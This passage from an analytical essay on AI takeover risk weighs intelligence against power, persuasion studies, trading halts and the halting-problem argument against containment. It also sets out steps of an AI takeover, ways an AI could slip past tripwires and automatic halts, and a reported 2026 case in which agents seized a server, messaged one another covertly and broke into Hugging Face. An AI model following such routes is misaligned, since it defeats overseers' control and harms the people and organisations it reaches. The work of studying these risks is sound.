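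Cullen and colleagues know about this drawback, which follows from the design. An agent that values the extra coins enough to press the button has the same reason to keep people away from its switch. People can often avoid the drawback, because they decide how long the agent runs and can leave it on when the work is worth finishing. They would lose more when only the agent could tell that another hour would make a great difference, because it wouldn't sacrifice any of its work to get that hour.

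## A genius speeded up a thousandfold: how much power does intelligence give?

An agent that resists its off switch still has to win the contest that follows. The Godzilla scenario assumes that a superintelligence would win because it would be so much more intelligent than the people trying to stop it. Pinker thinks this treats intelligence as a superpower. In June 2022 he put the objection to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. Aaronson published the exchange on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

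### Einstein in a simulated study

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In basketball, for example, a strategy that is clever under professional rules may be foolish under college rules, and a winning strategy is stupid for a team that wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He predicted that engineers would keep building better gadgets, such as self-driving cars or programs that predict how proteins fold, but that nobody would build an omnipotent superintelligence.

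Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, since Einstein took about a year and then another ten. If the mind is a kind of computation, such an AI is possible in principle, because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He wanted to show that the idea of superintelligence makes sense, which would leave only the engineering in doubt.

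He then added the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen, and Pinker himself. All would run at the same speed and could work with thousands of fast copies of themselves and others. Aaronson thought these minds would quickly become the main intellectual force on earth, though they would have only a limited ability to manipulate the physical world.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." Einstein was weak on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. To secure peace, Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to such a government. Thinking faster would only have led the two men to the same proposals sooner.

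Pinker also argued that speed helps little in the search for a scientific theory, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra binary digit needed to state a theory doubles the number of candidates, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten digits longer, since 2^10 is 1,024. Scientists make progress by looking in the right places, which depends on the quality of their thinking.

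Aaronson answered in the comments that he had already allowed for this. His AI starts with all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and the extra speed is added to that. He accepted that Einstein might have achieved little more with an extra thousand years, but called this a radical position rather than a reasonable default.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a better case for Pinker's side. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution, and he expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis agreed that a fast Einstein would have finished general relativity within a week, but he doubted that anyone could know how much more Einstein would have achieved. The real Einstein spent decades on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics, and a faster one might have spent centuries on it. Aaronson's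 larger group partly answers this objection, because so many different minds are less likely to all pursue the same dead end.

Pinker also objected that people wrongly imagine an intelligent tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson replied that an AI could be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone. People have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, usually because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them. He thought that even if every AI had a narrow goal, people might end up in something like a giant preschool run by AIs that were better than them at every well-defined task. People might still have an off switch, but they would have less reason to trust their own judgement about when to use it.

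### What the extra speed is worth

Pinker also argued that discovery depends on experiments. Space probes and clinical trials take time to produce data, however fast scientists think, so speeding up their thinking a thousandfold would not speed up science by the same amount. Aaronson himself had said that his Einstein would face excruciating waits for results. At that speed, a one-day experiment would feel like almost three years, and a ten-second pause in a conversation like almost three hours.

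Suppose thinking takes up a share f of the time a research project needs, waiting takes up the rest, and only the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/1000 years, so the total speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/1000). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs in which only some parts can run faster.

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Total speed-up | Time for ten years of research | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
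|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 years | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 year | 10 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 40 days | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1 week | 1,000 |

Pinker can point out that most of the thousandfold gain disappears unless thinking takes up nearly all of a project's time. Speeding up thought even more would add little. *The Problem* notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. With thought sped up that much, a project with f = 0.99 would go only about 100 times faster, compared with 91 times at Aaronson's speed. Extra copies of the AI could run more experiments at once if they had the laboratories, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years.

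Aaronson can reply that a tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a century of research into a decade. A better thinker might also need fewer experiments or learn more from old ones, which would raise f. One reader of the debate argued that a fast enough mind could have worked out special relativity in 1862, 43 years before Einstein did, because the theory needed only Newtonian mechanics and a theory of electromagnetism that physicists already had by then.

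The value of f also varies a lot between tasks. In Go it is nearly 1, because the whole game can run inside a computer. *The Problem* cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and became far better than any human player in three days. Much of programming is similar, including finding ways to break into other computers, but building a factory or testing a drug is not. A superintelligence might therefore be able to break into computers long before it could build its own power station. People would have more time to stop a plan that depended on physical work, if they noticed it.

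The same question arises over AI research, where Good expected an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AIs that improve AI could set off feedback loops strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Sceptics reply that researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more computers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes how economists make this objection precise. If T is the amount of thinking and C the amount of computing, and both count equally, research proceeds at a rate of (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ). The number ρ measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

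Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ is −1. In that case, a thousandfold increase in thinking only doubles the speed of research, but at ρ = −0.2 it makes research about ten times faster. The sceptics take their value of ρ from studies of the wider economy, and the article objects that these are weak evidence about AI research. The objection is reasonable, since a small change in ρ makes a large difference.

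### A takeover in outline

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a fictional story of an AI takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A takeover of this kind needs roughly the following steps:

1. A company trains an AI that ends up with aims nobody intended, and the AI conceals them.
2. The AI gets copies of itself running on computers outside the company's control.
3. It obtains money and gets people to work for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them.
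4. It gains the means to do enormous harm.
5. It acquires enough machinery to manage without people, who can no longer stop it.

The two authors expect a real superintelligence to find a better plan than any they could invent, so they don't offer their story as a forecast. In the same way, a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But chess players start with equal forces, and even the best program would lose to a beginner if it had only a king. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would win unless it starts with enough resources or can get them before people react.

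Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible* that the book leaves too much unexplained. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objected that the book never argues for the claim in its title. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, went further in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026). He argued that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence, which covers both predicting the world and steering it.

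Chilson says that predicting something and controlling it are different abilities. An economist can understand a market but not direct it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but not clear it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online material that the two abilities blend, because a system sometimes has to act to predict, for example by running an experiment. Chilson answers that a weather model that could run experiments would forecast better but still couldn't control the weather.

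He is right that the definition proves nothing about what engineers will build. *The Problem*, from the institute that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, gives a better reason to expect AIs that steer. Customers want systems that can finish long tasks, and such systems have to keep pursuing a goal when something gets in the way.

Chilson also claimed that language models only predict, while the parts of an agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary programs that people write and can understand. This was already a poor description of the leading agents when his review appeared in January 2026, because developers train the language model itself to plan and use tools. Some of these agents broke into real organisations' computers later that year.

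Chilson's point about complex systems is more useful. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets and societies that react to whatever it does, sometimes in ways nobody can predict, so a long, detailed plan for taking over the world is unlikely to work as written. But the same uncertainty would hamper the people trying to stop it, and predicting slightly better than the other side may be enough to win.

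### Genius without a society

Katja Grace, who had led the online discussion of Bostrom's book, doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares a Stone Age genius with an average person in modern America. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from the knowledge and institutions that other people have built up.

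Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A hundred minds at Aaronson's speed could in principle have done as much thinking as the whole workforce. But many of the workers were building and running plants to make uranium and plutonium, and the fast minds would have needed somebody to do that.

Her objection works best against a single AI that is only somewhat more intelligent than a person. Aaronson's thousands of minds would be a society in themselves, and Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity knows. But these AIs would still depend on what people allowed them to do. An AI that can't own property or hold office earns money for its owner. Its opponents would also have AI tools, so it would have to outdo people equipped with them.

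Grace also doubts that greater intelligence usually brings control. She points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and cites a rough estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. The elephant example is weak evidence, because elephants have little to gain from ruling gnats. The income comparison is limited too, because no high earner can make ten thousand copies of himself overnight, as an AI might. Still, the comparisons show that intelligence is one advantage among several, and an AI might begin without the others, such as money, allies and other people's trust.

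A takeover would also have to be worth the effort. Grace says that ruling the universe would help her find romance but would take an absurd amount of effort, and she thinks the same is true of almost any human goal. An AI might find a takeover easier than a person would, but the takeover would have to be far easier before it became the best way to pursue a goal such as selling more goods for Amazon. Grace still considers the danger a reasonable concern, but she sees no good argument that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. The leaders of Yudkowsky's institute put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively.

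### When more intelligence stops helping

In early 2023 the political writer Richard Hanania asked, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, how an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could get from a computer in Silicon Valley to ruling China. He argued that most problems show steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. Extra intelligence adds nothing on very easy problems, such as understanding that 5 × 5 = 25, and barely helps on very hard ones, such as predicting the size of the world economy in 2250. He thought people overestimate the value of intelligence because they notice the narrow band of problems that a genius can solve and an ordinary person can't. He called himself a complete novice on AI and said his confidence was low.

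Hanania then considered how an AI might learn to take over the world. A chess program can practise on a perfect copy of the game, but an AI practising on a simulated world would need to check that the simulation was accurate, and he thought it could do so only if it already controlled the real world. Societies are also hard to simulate because the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. Three guests at a party form 3 pairs, six form 15, and a thousand form 499,500.

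The AI could instead take one step at a time and outwit whoever stood in its way. But each step would bring stronger opponents, and people would have longer to respond or to build other AIs to oppose it. Hanania suggested that a superintelligence would foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient.

His argument about testing is too strong, because an AI could test parts of its model without controlling the world. A company learns which advertisement works by showing two versions to different customers, and an AI could test methods of persuasion the same way. But it would learn much less from small tests about how a government would react to a takeover attempt, which it could make only once.

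Readers also objected that the AI might simply find a way to kill everyone, or threaten to, rather than rise through ordinary politics as Hanania had pictured. He later counted this among the most important objections. Killing people requires less understanding of them than governing them does. But the AI would need electricity, replacement parts and repairs, which people now provide. If it killed everyone before it had machines to do this work, it would soon shut down too. That gives it a reason to wait for the last step of the takeover, which involves much physical work and would gain the least from faster thinking.

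### Locking up the tools

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired Air Force colonel, argues that people should worry less about the intelligence and more about what it can use. He calls the mind the central system, and the weapons, laboratories, machines and words through which it affects the world peripheral systems. A superintelligence with no peripheral systems could harm nobody. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. He couldn't have done so in Switzerland, where he would not have had that apparatus.

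Sotos also rejects the idea that a superintelligence would foresee and evade every defence. Even if it devised an unbeatable plan within minutes, the plan might require billions of doses of something or transmitters across the whole world, and people could still disrupt it during the "vulnerability window" while these were being made. He recommends putting dangerous tools out of reach beforehand, as the United States has tried to do with controls that prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons. Such safeguards wouldn't depend on understanding the mind that wants to use the tools, and they would also protect against malicious people, who already exist.

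Sotos argues that a superintelligence would add little to existing dangers. In Sotos's model, N people can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for t years is then (1 − P)^(Nt), which falls to one half after ln 0.5 / (N ln(1 − P)) years. With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, that takes 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P shortens the time by only 28 days.

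The result depends heavily on giving the superintelligence the same P as a single biologist. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, about as dangerous as 50,000 such biologists. By his formula, adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the 231 years to about 13. He says that 50,000 people with this ability are likely to exist before any such machine does. That may be a good reason to secure laboratories first, but it doesn't make superintelligence unimportant.

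His practical advice still holds despite this objection. It wouldn't change an AI's motives, but it could greatly slow the AI in gaining the means to do great harm. But people have to guard the tools, and an AI that can't get into a locked laboratory may be able to talk to someone who has the key.

### How well AI can persuade

In stories of AI takeover, people are often easy to manipulate. Adam Elkus complains in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that only the human characters run into difficulties. Real people lie, misunderstand and act against their own interests. Vladimir Putin controlled a whole state, yet his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear about Ukraine, and his invasion went badly wrong. Elkus expects a scheming AI to meet swindlers and false data too, though he says this doesn't decisively refute the stories.

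His examples also show why people might fail to stop an AI. He points out that American health authorities had trouble getting the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. If stopping an AI required millions of people to act together, the same stubbornness might protect it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured how persuasive current AI systems are. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in people's ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

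The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

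| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the debaters or members of the public had an estimated effect reliably larger than the AI's. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

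The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't spot the false ones.

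This is a small version of Aaronson's thought experiment, and it could give some support to both him and Pinker. Speed alone turned a system that matched expert debaters into one that beat them, although its listeners still read at human speed. But it gained only about four points, and more than half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it afterwards.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could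 no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation.

Unlike a guard, these participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they risked little or nothing by agreeing. A guard who helped a dangerous AI might lose her job or go to prison, and her colleagues could warn her about the AI. The experiments tested only text, so they don't show how well an AI would compete with a trusted friend arguing face to face. But the experiments also limited each conversation to ten turns, while an AI working beside the same people every day would have months to win them over, and could repeat arguments whose effects would otherwise fade.

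An AI may also need only a few helpers, and it can talk to many people at once. If it approached 10,000 people and each had one chance in a thousand of agreeing, it could expect about ten helpers. The other 9,990 or so would refuse, and any of them could raise the alarm. The AI would do much better if it could tell beforehand who was likely to agree, but Elkus doubts that any intelligence can reliably make that kind of prediction about individual people.

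## Trading halts, and a proof that harm cannot always be predicted

If a stop is automatic, a persuasive AI can't talk anyone out of using it. Financial exchanges have used automatic stops since the late 1980s. When prices move too far or too fast, a preset rule suspends trading for everyone, without anyone having to work out why the prices moved. On 6 May 2010, one of these rules interrupted a collapse that people could hardly follow, let alone explain. The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), and soon regained most of it.

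### Five seconds in Chicago

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and stock markets, gave the official account of this Flash Crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

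Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They didn't want to keep the contracts, so they passed them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program go faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would aim to sell 900. If the fast traders then passed another 10,000 among themselves, it would aim to sell 1,800, although nobody new wanted to own any. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at one point these firms traded 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds and ended up holding only about 200 more. By 2.45 the E-Mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and offers to buy it had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

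At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, because the orders already waiting threatened to push the price past a preset limit. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared, according to the passage of the report that Mother Jones (2010) quotes. The E-Mini then rose 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes. The pause broke the feedback without repairing or switching off the program that had set off the fall, which FOW notes went on selling into the rising market until 2:51.

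An essay published by PBS gives the pause slightly too much credit when it says that the exchange saved the day with a simple action. The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after 2.45. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2.40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The E-Mini might also have recovered by itself.

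Still, Kirilenko and colleagues found the pause useful enough to recommend more pauses like it. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In June 2010, the SEC had already approved a rule that stops trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

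Bostrom discusses the crash early in *Superintelligence*. The people who designed the selling program assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers. This was usually true, but the program kept acting on the assumption after it had become false. An ordinary algorithm, he writes, "does not care that we clasp our heads" in horror at what it is doing (quoted in Grossi 2016, a blog post about the book). Bostrom also credits automation with ending the fall. The exchange had installed the pause because it expected a crash might be too fast for people to stop. He takes this as a reason to build in automatic safeguards rather than rely on people watching a machine while it runs.

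The crash also bears on the disagreement between Hunt and Leike over a sudden jump in AI's abilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that markets adopted high-frequency trading over years, but the collapse took minutes. Gradual progress gives people time to install a pause, as Leike would hope, but it doesn't guarantee them time to think once something goes wrong.

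### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, had no automatic pause on the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

The program ran on eight servers. A technician installing an update missed one of them, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a marker that had once switched on the old code, so orders with this marker switched it on again on the eighth server. The old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, because Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and hadn't tested the code afterwards. While handling 212 orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about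 $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and the staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. They looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

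This program was neither intelligent nor hostile, and Knight could presumably have disconnected it at any time. But nobody had told the technicians when to do so, and they tried to understand the fault before stopping the program. With an automatic limit, they would not have had to decide. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit would have stopped trading within about a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for this program.

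### China's four days

A pause can also make matters worse. After a stock market crash in 2015, China's regulators introduced a circuit breaker, an automatic halt for the whole market. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The rule took effect on 4 January 2016 and closed the market that afternoon. On 7 January it closed the market less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulators suspended the rule that evening.

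Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before trading stops, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. After the first halt in China, a further fall of just two percentage points would close the market for the day, which left little room for anyone who still wanted to sell. The regulators concluded that the rule had done more harm than good. But Chinese shares also fell heavily later that month without the rule, so it probably explains only part of the selling. The pause in Chicago lasted only five seconds, so traders had little reason to sell ahead of it.

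Unlike the programs in Chicago and at Knight, the Chinese sellers knew the rule and changed their behaviour because of it. A superintelligence could do the same. It might hurry to finish before a halt or keep its activity just below the level that would trigger one.

### The halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no safeguard can, in every case, predict what a program will do and block only the harmful actions. Such a safeguard would seem much better than blunt rules, given their drawbacks.

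Containment usually means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. Alfonseca and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligent machine is containable only if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Sealing an AI in a vault with no outside connection would not count, because the vault would also block everything useful.

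Their argument rests on a result about computer programs in general. Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten. Others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. Mathematicians have long suspected that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, but nobody has proved it. A program could check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. It will stop only if the mathematicians are wrong, so nobody knows whether it will. Watching it run doesn't settle the question, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

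The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can do this correctly every time. In a simplified form of his argument, we assume that such a checker exists. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops at once if it is no.

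Suppose someone gives the contrary program its own text as input. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem:

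1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input and always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that certainly harms people.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops and harms nobody if T runs forever.
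5. Use Harm to examine HaltHarm, without running it. The answer also reveals whether T stops.
6. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on the nature of the harm. It would work just as well if HaltHarm ended by printing a word instead. Rice's theorem, a more general result, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide in every case whether another program has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues note that this even rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent. It also rules out a general test for whether a program accepts exactly one password, although people write and use password checkers all the time.

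Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on an input as complicated as the state of the world, and that it has at least one way to harm people. This is the weakest step in the argument, because being able to run any program doesn't make every use of a machine unpredictable. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and its owner can still know that it is only running a calculator.

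### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers all possible programs together, so it doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that only prints the date, for example, is clearly harmless. A checker could also answer "don't know" in difficult cases and block those programs along with the harmful ones. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones. The proof excludes only a checker that always reaches an answer and never makes either kind of mistake.

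Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard such questions can be. These are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they stop. In 2016 the best one anyone had found with five states, or internal settings, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. No general method can settle all such cases. But in 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled every remaining five-state program and proved that none beats the best one known in 2016. This took years of work and special arguments for the hardest programs, and the six-state case is still open.

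Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easier to check. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should, already works for restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. That may be true if the restrictions apply to the whole system, but Carey's proposal requires engineers to verify only a small shutdown module. The rest could be as complicated as its makers liked, provided it couldn't interfere with the module.

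The proof also concerns harm at any future time, however distant. To learn only whether HaltHarm will do harm within its next million steps, people can run T by itself for a million steps and see whether it stops. For an AI that acts in the world, though, a checker would also have to simulate the world, including the people in it, before the AI acted.

Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, but people are confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence. One good reason for doubt, which doesn't come from the proof, is that ordinary programs don't search for the cases that a checker gets wrong. KataGo was reliable against normal opponents but lost to one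 that had practised finding its mistakes. A checker that was right about nearly every program might fail in the same way against an AI that could choose which program to run.

### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy goes further and says the problem of controlling a superintelligence can be shown to have no solution. Hunt drew on him in arguing that people can't understand or predict advanced AI. In their joint Nautilus essay, Yampolskiy adds that people would have to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict exactly how it would pursue its goals, and that they can't verify their conclusions about what it is planning. This leaves them with only probabilistic confidence in their control, which he considers unacceptable when so much is at stake.

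This is an argument about how much risk people should accept, and it doesn't show that control is impossible. A safeguard that works 99 times in 100 gives people a good deal of control, even if nobody should rely on it to protect civilisation. Some safeguards also work without explanation or prediction. The exchange's computers interrupted the Flash Crash with a five-second pause in trading, almost five months before regulators published their account of it.

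Yampolskiy also appeals to history. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he co-wrote, claims that every known safety or security measure has eventually failed. Its list of AI failures includes the Flash Crash, which it blames on trading software, but software also imposed the trading pause that interrupted the fall. A measure may work many times before it fails. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence might need only one failure, which is a serious point if people can't correct the failure afterwards.

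His objection to pulling the plug is harder to answer. He argues that a superintelligence would be in the cloud in multiple copies, so people wouldn't know what to unplug. All E-Mini trades went through one exchange, which could stop them together, but there is no single place to stop software that survives as copies on other people's computers. A halt also does little about anything it doesn't cover, as when shares went on falling after 2.45.

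### The cost of a crude rule

A pause rule stops everything when some simple measurement passes a limit. Alfonseca's proof doesn't apply to it, because the rule doesn't have to separate harmful programs from harmless ones. For the same reason, it will sometimes stop a system that was doing no harm. Suppose a company monitors a million agent tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous. If its alarm detects all ten but also goes off for 1 per cent of the harmless tasks, the company will get about 10,000 false alarms a day. Staff who had to review every alarm might soon stop acting on them, just as Knight's staff didn't act on the 97 e-mails.

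Whether the company could tolerate so many false alarms depends on how much work each one interrupts. If an alarm paused a single task for five seconds, all 10,000 pauses would add up to about 14 hours across a million tasks. If each alarm shut down the whole system for an hour, the system would hardly ever run. Short, narrow pauses can therefore have much more sensitive triggers than long ones. The Chinese rule had a fairly sensitive trigger and a very long pause.

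A rule can also measure the wrong thing. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that caused the trouble. It also checked prices, when the problem was the number of trades. The SEC's 10 per cent rule has a similar gap, since 38 of the 75 shares that Knight disturbed most moved by more than 5 per cent but not by more than 10.

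Bostrom suggests tripwires, which shut an AI down if it does something it should never do. Grossi mentions one called the "Ethernet port of Eden", a false internet connection that leads to a shutdown switch. It would probably catch an AI that tried every connection it found, but would be much less likely to catch one that could recognise a trap or had read about this tripwire.

The rule must also take effect before the damage is permanent. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May because they had a record of each one and nobody had died. People can't undo the release of a virus, and they may not be able to retrieve a copy of an AI once it is on computers elsewhere. A rule meant to prevent such harm has to be triggered by earlier signs, such as an attempt to open a forbidden connection. Harmless programs produce these signs too, so acting earlier causes more false alarms.

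After a pause, somebody has to decide whether to restart the system, as AI companies found when they ordered pauses in 2026. Trading in Chicago could safely resume after five seconds because buyers had returned, but an AI with a bad goal would still have that goal however long the pause lasted. Its operators would have to find the fault, keep the system off and lose its work, or restart it and hope the rule would catch it again.

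## The AI incidents of 2026: who noticed, and how they were stopped

In early July 2026, OpenAI resumed tests of AI agents that had taken control of one of its internal servers. Staff had taken the server offline two days earlier and closed the gaps they had found. Within about a day of the restart, the agents were back on the internet, which they were not supposed to reach. That weekend they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI didn't work out that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July.

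Most of the timings come from OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That left out the weeks before the intrusion, when staff had their best chances to prevent it.

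### Six weeks of warnings

The server was meant to supply agents with software. From 12 May, agents in OpenAI's training runs also used it to leave messages for one another. Around 26 May, when some of them first reached the internet through the server, a team at the company saw both the messages and forbidden connections.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. Staff mistook this for a harmless part of the test, and those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.

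The agents had gained an administrator's powers over the server the day before, and kept them for more than a week. They used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and the staff who came to restore it the next day discovered how much control the agents had. The staff took it offline that day and had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the noticeboard or understand why it mattered.

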